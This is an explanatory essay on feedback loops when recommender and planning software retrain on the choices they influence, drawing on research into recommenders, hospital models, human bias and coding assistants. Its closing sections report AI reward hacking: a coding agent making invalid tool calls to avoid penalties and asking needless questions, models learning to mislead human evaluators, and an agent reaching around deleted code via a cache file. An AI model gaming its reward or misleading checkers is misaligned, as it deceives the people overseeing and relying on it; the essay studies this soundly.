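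Familiarity can harden the result. After some weeks of type X plans, the planner may approve them more readily because she has learned where their problems usually are. If this raised her acceptance of X to 65% straight away, the chance of its record ever falling to 40% would drop from 15% to 9%. If her acceptance reached 72% after a year, even a fair test of both types would favour X, by 72% to 70%. The test would describe her current responses correctly. But Y might have reached 82% if the recommender had spent the year proposing Y instead. (Her judgement of plans may also have changed, which is the subject of the next section.)

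### Many users and one model

The depot example has one planner and two types of plan. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated 100 users who shared a recommender like those on shopping and film sites. They kept each user's preferences fixed, so changing preferences couldn't explain any change in behaviour.

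In each round, every user chose one item. The choice depended on how good the item looked to that user and how high it was on the list. An item in tenth place had to look more than six times as good as the first item to be chosen ahead of it. The recommender then treated the choice as evidence of what the user liked, without allowing for the item's position.

Chaney and colleagues measured how much each user's choices overlapped with those of the most similar user, and compared this with the overlap under ideal recommendations. When they trained the recommender only once, after 50 rounds, the overlap rose slightly and then returned to the ideal level. When they retrained it every round for 90 rounds, the overlap kept growing beyond that level, but the benefit users got from their choices did not grow to match. This happened with every method they tried except random recommendations. The users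 who benefited least generally had the most overlap.

*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) gives a smaller example with two film viewers. A recommender that learns from its own past choices wrongly infers that the two have the same taste, but one that recommends films at random doesn't.

If a haulage firm used one model for several depots, the depots' plans might become more alike than their roads and customers justify. The simulation is only a loose guide to this, because its users received ten new items each round and never chose the same item twice, while depot planners choose among similar plans every day.

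Chaney and colleagues also point out that tests on data collected under one recommender are biased towards other recommenders that resemble it. If the depot tests a new program on last year's log, and nearly every plan in that log is type X, a program that always proposes X will look accurate.

### When interest feeds on itself

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) studied a more general version of the familiarity effect. In their model, a user's interest in an item changes each time the recommender shows it. They call the process degenerate if that interest can move arbitrarily far from where it started.

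In the simplest case, the planner's interest in an item has a balance point, and each showing multiplies the distance from that point by 1 + *k*. If *k* is 0.01, the distance doubles about every 70 showings and grows without limit. If *k* is −0.01, the distance halves about every 69 showings, and the interest settles at the balance point. The loop is harmless in this second case, where the effect of familiarity wears off. The software affects how quickly the interest changes, by showing the item more or less often, but it doesn't determine which case applies.

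Jiang and colleagues then simulated a user whose interests did run away, with 100 items to choose from and five shown at a time. Within 5,000 steps, four of the five recommenders had narrowed both their selections and the user's strongest interests to about five items. The fifth chose items at random, and the user's interests still drifted, but much more slowly. A recommender given the user's exact current interests caused faster degeneration than two that had to learn them from clicks, so more accurate prediction can make this kind of drift worse.

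A steady supply of new items slowed the process and, with some of the recommenders, stopped it. A depot gets new orders every morning but few new types of plan, so it would probably benefit less. Jiang and colleagues built the runaway interests into the simulation, so its results aren't evidence that real users, let alone planners, respond this way.

### Performative prediction

A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default, charges a higher interest rate, and so makes default more likely. If the bank retrains its model on the borrower's default, the new model will learn partly from the effect of the old one.

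One of their examples, about a biased coin, also works for the depot. Suppose the screen shows the software's forecast of how likely the planner is to accept each plan, and she leans towards the forecast. Without it, she would accept familiar plans 60% of the time and unfamiliar ones 40%, which is 10 points either side of 50%. If the software forecasts θ points either side of 50%, her actual rates are 10 + 0.3θ points either side. Each retraining sets the new forecast to the rates in the latest data:

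θ(new) = 10 + 0.3 × θ(old)

Starting from zero, the forecast goes to 10, then 13, then 13.9, and settles at 10 / (1 − 0.3), or about 14.3. The software now correctly forecasts that she will accept 64.3% of familiar plans. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model. The forecasts would look accurate when checked against the log, even though 4.3 points of her acceptance rate come from the forecast itself.

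A stable model is not necessarily the best one, even at prediction. In this example the average squared error is lowest when θ is 10 / (1 − 0.6), or 25. The software then forecasts 75% for familiar plans and the planner accepts 67.5%. The forecast is too high, but it makes her choices more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds. A firm would probably not want an adviser that influences its planner in this way. Neither this model nor the stable one accounts for whether the vans arrive on time.

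Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles at a single stable point if three conditions hold:

- The loss is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards by at least some amount γ everywhere, so the data single out one best model.
- The loss is smooth, which means that its slope changes by at most β for each unit of change in the model or the data.
- The data are not too sensitive to the model. If each unit of change in the model shifts the data by at most ε, then ε must be less than γ/β.

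Each retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the forecast example, each round leaves 30% of the previous distance.

If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Suppose the software sends all nine vans to a loading bay because the bay was quiet yesterday. The vans crowd the bay, so the retrained software sends them elsewhere the next day. That leaves the bay quiet, so after another retraining the software sends all nine back. Perdomo and colleagues give a mathematical example that alternates in the same way. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a 2026 survey, notes that even when the conditions hold, retraining approaches the stable point but reaches it only in the limit, so in practice developers stop once the updates become small.

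The recommender that dropped type Y fails the first condition. It receives no data on Y, so its estimate for Y doesn't affect its loss. Any estimate below X's record will therefore survive retraining, which leaves the recommender settled on the worse plan.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that the stable model is close to the best predictor when the model has little influence on the data. If the loss isn't strongly convex, adding a squared penalty, like the one that split the depot's weight between lateness and usual areas, can make it so.

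These results are hard to apply to a depot. They assume that a model produces the same data whenever the firm uses it, but a planner who has seen type X plans for a year may respond differently from one who has never seen them. The guarantee for finite samples also needs an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of features, which a depot with one plan a day could not collect. Apart from the proofs, the paper's evidence is a credit-scoring simulation with real financial records but simulated reactions from applicants.

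### Hospital models that retrain on their own effects

The clearest measurements of error growth come from simulations with hospital records. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) trained models on about 31,000 intensive-care stays to predict whether a patient will die. They assumed that if a model wrongly predicts death and the clinician believes it, the patient receives palliative care instead of treatment and dies. The error then enters the next training set as a correct prediction.

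The clinician was simulated. Whenever the model raised a false alarm and the clinician trusted it, a program changed the outcome in the records. The false alarm rate is the share of surviving patients who the model predicted would die. When the clinician always trusted the model, this rate kept rising as the model retrained.

One set of runs measured how many new records a statistical test needed to detect the loop, and the test's false alarm rate at that point.

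| False alarm rate at the start | Original training records | New records before detection | False alarm rate at detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 40 | 25.4% |
| 5% | 1,000 | 440 | 5.1% |
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 26.5% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 60 | 10.0% |
| 20% | 100 | 30 | 45.6% |
| 20% | 1,000 | 20 | 19.2% |

The models that started with 1,000 records from before the loop had barely deteriorated by the time of detection, while those that started with 100 had become much worse. This is a problem for small planning operations, which can have few records. The transport company that used Learn-n-Route, for example, had only 201 daily plans.

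The problem also didn't show up in AUC, a common accuracy measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk. In a test with 50 updates, AUC stayed stable while false alarms increased. The model still put the patients in roughly the right order, but it classed more and more of them as likely to die. A firm that checks only whether its recommender ranks plans correctly could miss a similar shift in which plans score high enough to be shown.

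A firm can't avoid the problem simply by never retraining. It may have to choose between an out-of-date model and one that is learning its own mistakes. Without the feedback loop, a model that the researchers updated every year did much better than one they trained only on the first two years, but with the loop, the model they never updated did better.

Two years later, in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) looked at what makes the errors grow faster, using the hospital records and data on income and credit risk. Most of their tests assumed the worst case, in which every false alarm changes the recorded outcome. On the hospital data, when the false alarm rate started at 20%, a large neural network deteriorated much faster than a simple logistic model because it could fit the false records more closely. When the rate started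 at 10%, model size made no clear difference.

Frequent small updates also did more damage than occasional large ones when the model trained only on a moving window of recent records, but they were no worse when it kept its old data. This is because new errors make up a larger share of a recent window than of the whole log. Suppose a depot starts with 1,000 correct entries and adds 100 at each update, ten of them wrong. After ten updates, 5% of the whole log is wrong, but 10% of the latest 1,000 entries are. Learn-n-Route weights the latest plans much more heavily than older ones, so it would be especially vulnerable if its planners began accepting its mistakes.

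People who question the model slow the drift. In the 2020 simulations, false alarms generally grew more slowly when the clinician trusted the model only some of the time. In the 2022 study, a model with a 20% false alarm rate deteriorated less when people stopped half of its errors at random than a model with a 10% rate whose errors all went through. A depot planner who scrutinizes recommendations slows drift in the same way, but automation bias weakens this effect.

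### When a good warning looks wrong

Correct predictions can damage later training too. Suppose the depot's software warns that Friday deliveries to a school will be late, so the planner adds a van and they arrive on time. If the software trains on a log that records the punctual deliveries but not the extra van, it will learn that Friday deliveries run on time and stop warning her. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) analyses this problem mathematically for models that firms and hospitals update without allowing for the models' own effects.

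One model can also distort the data for other models. University of Michigan IHPI's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes a Mount Sinai study in which acting on one model's sepsis predictions could also prevent deaths, which would distort the data for a new model that predicts death. At a depot, a route recommender could similarly distort the data for a separate program that forecasts overtime.

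So outcome measures don't free a firm from the loop unless it also records what the planner did in response to the recommendation.

### Evidence from systems in use

Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) come closest to a recent field measurement in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*. They used surveys and patients' charts to follow 100 consecutive alerts from CHARTwatch, which has warned staff at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto about deteriorating patients since 2020. Clinicians said they had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34. Their agreement was associated with what they did next.

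The researchers used these observations to choose realistic values for a model of retraining. In the setting closest to what they saw at the hospital, an alert prevented a bad outcome 10% of the time. They estimate that contamination would change the AUC by less than 2% at each retraining, but that the changes would add up. This effect is much milder than the worst cases in the earlier simulations. It is still a projection, because the researchers measured how clinicians responded to alerts but did not follow a live model through repeated retraining.

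Evidence from consumer websites is mixed, and none of it comes from planners. Adam and colleagues cite Malik's analysis of the American property site Zillow, which found that the site's published price estimates amplified errors in house prices, particularly when the estimates were too high. Jiang and colleagues cite one study in which the films that a site recommended became less varied over time, and another in which Facebook users' own choices narrowed what they read more than its algorithm did.

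### When loops stay harmless

In some of the 2020 hospital study's simulations with simple artificial data, the model got worse at first and then recovered, even though the loop continued. It kept receiving correct records along with the false ones, and the pattern was simple enough to learn anyway. A depot's model may recover in a similar way if the planner usually checks the plans and the reward function has only a few weights.

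*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) identifies another condition that limits drift. It studied models that train on a mix of human data and their own outputs, in image classification, visual role-labelling and language modelling. Loops were often more stable when the outputs resembled random samples from what the model had learned, because such outputs tend to keep the proportions in the data. If planners used type X on 60% of past mornings, a recommender that proposed X on 60% of mornings would roughly preserve the balance. One that always proposed the most common type would propose X every day, and if the planner accepted most of these plans, the log would soon contain little else. Keeping the balance limits drift, but also preserves any habits in the original data.

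A planner can propose an option that the recommender has stopped showing, a safeguard that film sites mostly lack. When the depot planner rejects a type X plan, she may replace it with a type Y plan of her own. If the program counts her replacement as a success for Y, three such overrides raise Y's record from two out of five to five out of eight, or 62.5%. That could be enough to overtake X. The recommender would then propose Y again and learn from her responses how good it is.

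This works only if the program learns from replacements as well as from acceptances and rejections, and if the planner still thinks of type Y plans after months of seeing only type X on the screen.

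## Can the recommendations change the planner's own judgement?

Months of seeing only type X plans may also change how the planner judges plans. If so, every later entry in the choice log, which the software trains on, will reflect that change.

The planner's preferences may change, so that she minds lateness less, for example. Or she may want the same thing but get worse at making a good plan herself for lack of practice. She would then accept more proposals even if they were no better.

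### Mistakes that outlast the advice

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) tested whether people keep making an AI system's mistakes after they stop using it. Participants judged whether images of invented tissue samples contained more dark or more light cells. Some of them saw advice labelled as coming from an AI system. In the first experiment, this advice was right for 50 of the 60 samples and wrong for the other ten, which all had 40% dark cells.

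That experiment had 169 students. Those with the advice misclassified an average of 2.2 of the ten misleading samples, compared with 0.7 for those without it. The standardised difference was 0.59, which is usually considered medium-sized. The next two experiments had almost 200 online participants each and added a second phase. The table shows how often people misclassified the misleading samples.

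| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2, advice first | 35% (with advice) | 18% (without) |
| Experiment 2, no advice | 6% (without) | 5% (without) |
| Experiment 3, advice first | 37% (with advice) | 33% (without) |
| Experiment 3, advice second | 7% (without) | 37% (with advice) |

In both experiments, people who no longer had the advice made far more of these mistakes than people who had never had it. Practising alone first did not protect people once the advice began. Noticing that the advice was sometimes wrong, as 81% of participants in the third experiment did, was not enough to protect them either.

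Vicente and Matute suggest that participants either learned a wrong rule or needed time to start looking carefully again. The second phase also included five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, and nobody had received advice on samples of this kind. People who had used the advice tended to classify them in the direction of its error (3.7 out of five in the third experiment, against 2.7 in the other group). Careless participants should have split them about evenly, so this result favours the explanation that they had learned a rule.

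The second phase came straight after the first, so the experiments don't show whether the effect would last a week. The participants also had no experience of the task, whereas a planner has years of it. There is some evidence from professionals, though. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, a later study, cites a case reported by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians' decisions changed unintentionally after repeated exposure to a model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had intuitively worked out the model's criteria.

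### Small biases that grow

The advice in those experiments had a fixed error that the researchers invented. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) studied an error that began with people. They showed 50 participants arrays of 12 faces, each array for half a second, and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half the arrays were sad, but participants answered "sad" 53% of the time.

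The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it classified 65% of new arrays as sad. Another 50 people answered "sad" 49.9% of the time before they saw any of the network's answers. In the next trials, they gave an initial answer to each array, saw the network's answer, and could then change theirs. Their initial answers were "sad" 51% of the time in the first block of these trials and 61% in the sixth.

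When Glickman and Sharot replaced the network with people, the bias didn't grow. Participants who had studied the first group's answers judged 55% of arrays to be sad. Another 50 people, who saw those participants' answers, judged 50.6% of arrays to be sad before the interaction and 51.5% during it, a difference well within chance. People changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the network, but in 11% of disagreements with a person.

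The network's answers were more biased than the human partners', so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of believing that advice comes from a machine. In two further groups, the researchers swapped the labels, describing the network as a person to one group and human answers as an AI system's to the other. Both groups answered "sad" 55% of the time in the last block, so both the answers and the label seem to matter.

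The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were noisy. When the researchers trained it on correct answers with 3% switched to "sad", its bias stayed at 3 points. When they trained it on random answers, 53% of them "sad", it classified every array as sad, which is the most accurate guess when the answers contain no other pattern. A recommender at the depot would exaggerate a slight preference in the same way if it always proposed the planner's most common choice.

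Glickman and Sharot didn't retrain the network on the answers of the people it had influenced, so they observed only one pass through the feedback loop. They also leave open how long the bias lasts. Unlike participants in the face task, a depot planner can find out in the evening how late the vans ran and use that to correct her judgement.

### Endoscopists working without their software

The best-known field evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that in late 2021 began using software to highlight possible growths. From then on, examinations were randomly assigned by date to be done with or without the software.

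The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, so they had already learned to work without the software.

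The patients seen after the software was introduced were slightly younger and more of them were men, but the decline remained when Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. They did not adjust for workload. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre España that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. Allan Tucker, another AI professor, told Science Media Centre España that the department had also gone through other major changes. The study had no comparison centres that went without the software throughout, which could have shown the effect of such changes.

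Detection also fell on days when the software was on, to 25.3%, according to a media release on Scimex, a science news service. Something seems to have reduced detection on both kinds of day. The doctors may have been paying less attention, but a busier schedule would have the same effect. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per examination, but these are too rare for the study to rule out a modest change.

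The study therefore gives reason to look for skill loss but doesn't prove it. If the effect is real, it would also distort a common test of planning software, in which a firm switches the recommender off on random days and compares results. The software would look more valuable as the planner's unaided decisions got worse.

Endoscopists resemble planners more than online participants do, because they are professionals doing their own job. But none of these studies included planners or used a system that kept retraining on the choices of the people it advised.

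### Which of her views should count?

If the recommendations change what the planner wants, the firm has to decide whether the software should serve her earlier preferences, her later ones, or those she would hold on reflection.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this problem mathematically. A standard model of step-by-step decisions has one reward function. In theirs, the reward function can depend on the person's state of mind, θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The software's actions can change θ as well as the situation, so the same plan can score differently a month later. They call a problem "normatively ambiguous" if no way of acting is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

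Suppose the planner at the depot now makes punctual plans and dislikes plans built around familiar areas. Compared with continuing to make punctual plans, she scores each day of familiar-area plans at −1. But if she ran them for 20 days, she would come to like them and score each later day at +1. Without the software, her view would not change. Over 250 working days, familiar-area plans score −250 by the view she starts with and +250 by the view she ends with. If we score each day by the view she holds that day, the total is −20 + 230 = +210.

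Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that the software could have. The third column applies them to this example.

| Objective | How it scores plans | Familiar plans? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By her view each day | Yes | Can reward the software for changing her |
| Final reward | By her view at the end | Yes | Ignores her earlier objections altogether |
| Initial reward | By her view at the start | No | Can lock in a view she would have outgrown |
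| Natural shifts | By the views she would have had without the software | No | Gives up on helping her improve on those views |
| Constrained real-time | By her view each day, if the software leaves her views as they would have been | No | May permit almost no recommendations |
| Myopic | By today's view of today's plan only | No | Plans less well and can still influence her |
| Privileged reward | By one view that somebody selects as correct | Depends on the view | Somebody has to justify the selection |
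| ParetoUD | Allows only what every possible view rates at least as well as having no software | No | Often permits only inaction |

Using the planner's initial view doesn't always prevent the software from influencing her. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. Software that serves his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

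Preferences held on reflection come under privileged reward, where Carroll and colleagues also place proposals to correct for people's cognitive biases. Nobody can observe what the planner would want after ideal reflection, so somebody has to decide which of her views are biased.

Retraining doesn't solve this problem either. If a depot retrains the software each month on the planner's recent choices, the software follows her current view. If it helped to form that view, her new choices will seem to confirm the view.

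At a depot, the plan's stated goal can serve as the privileged reward, at least for lateness and cost. For things the goal leaves out, such as the value of a familiar driver or a fair share of early starts, the planner's judgement may be the only measure the firm has.

### Penalising changes in preference

An earlier paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), proposes a way to limit such changes before a firm deploys a recommender. A model trained on records of what users saw and chose infers each user's preferences and predicts how they would change under a different recommender. The developers can then compare the predicted changes with "safe shifts", changes they trust not to be harmful.

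They use two rough standards of safety: the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would develop under random recommendations. They train a recommender to show items that score well by both standards and by the user's current preferences, weighting all three equally. In a simulation, they compare it with one recommender that maximises current satisfaction over the long term and another that considers only the next choice.

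| Recommender | Score by current preferences | Score by initial preferences | Score by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender without a penalty satisfied users most, but it did so by shifting their preferences toward ones that were easier to satisfy. The penalty largely prevented this shift but reduced current satisfaction by about 30%. It worked nearly as well when the researchers trained the recommender on their estimated model of users instead of the simulated users. However, they had designed the simulation so that changing users' preferences would raise satisfaction, and they acknowledge that real preferences are more complicated.

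Random plans are impractical at a depot, so the penalty's second standard would have to come from the plans the planner makes on days without recommendations. Her views on those days would still reflect the recommendations she saw on other days. The penalty also applies to any departure from the two standards, including changes for the better.

### Telling learning from distortion

A planner may change her mind because the software has shown her something true. Perhaps she avoided familiar-area plans because she thought they ran late, and after 20 days she has seen that they don't. The scores would be the same as in the depot example, −1 at first and +1 later. Carroll and colleagues say of their own examples that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence look welcome.

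Glickman and Sharot found that an algorithm could make people's own estimates more accurate or more biased in the same task. They asked 120 people to estimate what percentage of moving dots went from left to right, each time before seeing an algorithm's answer. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. Working with an algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised their average bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points. In follow-ups with 50 people each, both effects grew with repetition.

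Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the measured influence was about equal. So asking a planner whether the software has affected her judgement won't reliably reveal a distortion.

Her unaided forecasts would be better evidence. She could write down how late she expects her own plan to run before she sees the recommendation. On days when the depot runs her plan, it can compare her forecast with the actual lateness. If her errors shrink after the recommender arrives, she has probably learned something. But the software might underestimate Friday lateness by 40 minutes because it has no data on school traffic. If she used to allow for that traffic and now makes the same mistake as the software, it has probably distorted her judgement. Both could happen to the same planner, so averaging her errors over all days might hide the distortion.

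The planner may also be able to give a reason that the firm can check. If she says the northern route is quicker before eight, the vans' journey times will show whether she is right.

A change in planners' judgement over time does not by itself show that the recommender caused it. The Shannon controllers rejected a quarter of their own solutions a few weeks later without any training on a recommender's advice, and the workload at the Polish centres changed along with the software. The strongest test would introduce the recommender at randomly selected depots first and compare unaided judgements there with those at depots still waiting for it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop as large as the endoscopists', from 28.4% to 22.4%, the test would need about 825 cases in each group. A single depot with one plan a day would take more than three years to produce that many.

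Forecasts and journey times can't show how many late hours a familiar driver is worth. To check whether the software has changed how the planner makes trade-offs like this, the firm could ask her to write them down before it arrives, then show them to her a year later alongside the plans she has seen since. If she returns to her earlier view, she had probably changed it more because of repetition than for good reasons. If she keeps the later view, the result is harder to interpret, because she might defend it just as sincerely if the software had changed her values.

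## What goes wrong when a system is trained to be accepted?

A developer can use the choice log to estimate what a planner wants, or can train the recommender directly to get its suggestions accepted, since acceptances are easy to collect and count. The best evidence on the effects of direct training comes from coding assistants, whose developers have trained on acceptances at a scale that no planning firm could match.

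Coding assistants are also easier to check than planning tools. A programmer responds to a suggestion almost at once, by pressing a key to accept it or typing on to reject it. According to Jain, Cursor needs only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of its Tab model and collect the data for the next training step. Developers can also run and test the code, whereas a depot can't repeat a day's deliveries. A fault that gets past all these checks would probably last longer at a depot. But a depot that logs one plan a day gives the training program far fewer chances to find a trick that wins acceptances.

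### Cursor Tab's reward

Wrong suggestions distract programmers, so Cursor wanted Tab to show nothing when it had little chance of being right. Jain explains the reward with a simplified version: 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one that the programmer rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

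0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

Showing a suggestion is therefore worthwhile only when *p* is above 25%. This threshold reflects a judgement that one accepted suggestion makes up for three rejected ones. A developer who thinks interruptions are worse than that could use rewards of 0.6 and −0.4, which raise the threshold to 40%. Cursor's real reward is more complicated and also accounts for the suggestion's size, but the simplified reward does not depend on whether the accepted code works.

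The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the one before it, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the old model made 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 250, the new one would make 790 and they would accept 32% of them, or 253. Rejections would fall from 750 to 537. That is a benefit to programmers, but it doesn't show that the accepted code got any better.

Hiding suggestions raises the acceptance rate by itself, as with Xiaomi's DevPiolt, and the effect can be large. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, used records from 535 programmers at Microsoft to predict which suggestions from another coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, programmers would reject. In their test data, programmers had accepted 22.5% of suggestions. A filter could have hidden 52.9% of all suggestions, and programmers had rejected 91.3% of the hidden ones. The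 acceptance rate for the rest works out at about 38%, but the filter would also have hidden a fifth of the suggestions that programmers accepted. (Mozannar and colleagues give a rate of 45.6%, which they expect to be an overestimate.)

GitHub, the code-hosting company that makes Copilot, reports a similar pattern for a feature that, like Tab, predicts the next edit. The last column of the table assumes that each new model had as many chances to make a suggestion as the one it replaced.

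| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, September 2025 | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot next edit, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot next edit, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot next edit, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

Of the Copilot releases, the April model had the smallest rise in acceptance rate but the largest rise in the number of accepted suggestions. It may not have been the best model, however, since developers complained that the feature was showing too many suggestions, and GitHub responded by making the May model offer suggestions less readily. A depot's recommender could similarly raise its acceptance rate by proposing nothing on snowy mornings, when the planner might most want help.

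### Why short suggestions win

Mozannar and colleagues also looked at software that uses predicted acceptance to choose which suggestion to show. They expected it to favour fragments, because the first line of a suggestion is more likely to be right than the whole.

Suppose a suggestion has three lines, and each has an 80% chance of being acceptable if the lines before it were acceptable. If the software shows all three together, the programmer accepts them 51% of the time, and the software earns an average of 0.26 under Tab's simplified reward. If it shows one line at a time and stops at the first rejection, it earns an average of 1.34, about five times as much for the same three lines, but the programmer has to stop and check up to three times.

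To test this, the researchers took 164 programming problems with known solutions and cut each solution off at every possible point. A model trained on the programmers' acceptances scored all the fragments. The full solution was correct, so a good ranking would put it first. When the model was given only the problem description, its top-scoring fragment was about equally likely to be any length. When it was also given some of the solution's opening lines, the top-scoring fragment fell within the first fifth of the solution in over 60 problems. In at least 40, it was a single token (a word, a symbol or a piece of a word).

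No programmer saw these fragments, and the model had learned only from suggestions Copilot had shown, which may already have been short. But GitHub describes the same tendency in its product. The company writes in *The road to better completions* that it optimised the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions.

GitHub therefore began to measure other things, including how many characters of the accepted suggestions stay in the code. This catches suggestions that a programmer accepts and soon deletes. A later model raised the number of retained characters by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. But an early version of that model, trained by reinforcement learning, wrote overlong suggestions with too many comments. GitHub doesn't say whether the character count caused this. It dealt with the problem by penalising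 unnecessary comments.

GitHub also checks whether projects still build and pass their tests with the suggested code. It trained the next-edit model first on recorded editing sessions and later by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on a large language model's grades against written criteria. GitHub still compares candidate models partly by acceptance rate before it decides which to release. Over one summer, it tested nearly thirty candidates and released none. Choosing among that many models by acceptance rate also favours whatever gets suggestions accepted, even if no model is trained on acceptances.

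GitHub announced in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) that from 24 April it would train on data from individual users of Copilot unless they opted out, including the suggestions they accept or modify and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. GitHub cites higher acceptance rates after it trained on data from Microsoft employees as evidence that such training works.

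Planning software could have the same bias towards small suggestions. A recommender that proposes moving one stop at a time will probably get more acceptances than one that proposes a whole new plan. Yet a dozen small changes, each acceptable by itself, could add up to a plan the planner would have rejected.

### Composer

Cursor also makes Composer, a coding agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code across a project. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains Composer on users' responses and releases a new version as often as every five hours.

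Cursor checked the results with A/B tests, which compare outcomes for users given different versions. With the new training, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response times fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, but whether an edit stays in the code is better evidence of its value than whether a user accepted it.

The training also produced two kinds of behaviour that Cursor didn't want. Composer works by making tool calls, which are instructions to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example in which the tool call was invalid. Suppose success scores 1 and failure scores −1. On a task with a 20% chance of success, a real attempt scores −0.6 on average, while an invalid call is discarded and so avoids the penalty. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely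 to fail. This gap in the scoring is enough to explain the calls, though Jackson and colleagues describe them as deliberate. Cursor closed the gap by counting invalid calls as failures.

The other behaviour was harder to classify as a fault. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so Composer could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the user a clarifying question instead. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward favoured them even when they weren't needed, and Composer made fewer and fewer edits. Cursor noticed the decline through its monitoring and changed the reward to stop it. Jackson and colleagues don't say how they found the broken calls.

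A planning firm could easily create the same gap. If the depot's log leaves out mornings when the recommender failed to produce a plan, training will never penalise those failures. If the software can hand a difficult morning's planning back to the planner without a penalty, training will encourage it to do so too often.

### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real users makes cheating more likely but also easier to catch. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users have work to finish and will object if the software doesn't help, so each trick produces a complaint that the developers can act on. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model.

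The argument depends heavily on that "if". It works best for faults that users can see, and even Cursor's problem of asking too many questions was discovered by monitoring how often Composer edited code.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when faults are hard to see. They recruited ten students with programming experience to judge whether programs written by a language model were correct. The students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests, but evaluators in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. To imitate this kind of checking, the researchers rewarded the model in training for passing the two easiest tests of each problem.

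After the model's training, the share of programs the students approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, but the share that were correct barely rose. On problems the model got wrong both before and after training, the students' rate of mistaken approval rose by 18.3 points. The programs had become harder to read and contained fewer of the errors people usually look for. In a similar experiment on reading questions, mistaken approval rose by 24.1 points.

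The models were small by current standards, and the programming reward only simulated approval. But the result shows how a system can get better at whatever people check while remaining wrong elsewhere. If the depot planner only has time to check total lateness and the largest customer, training on her approvals will favour plans that look good on those two points.

More thorough tests don't remove the problem. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature deleted from a project and was rewarded for passing the project's tests. In one case, the model recovered part of the deleted code's design from a leftover cache file. In another, it reconstructed a missing interface by decompiling a program. Cursor found these workarounds with separate monitoring tools.

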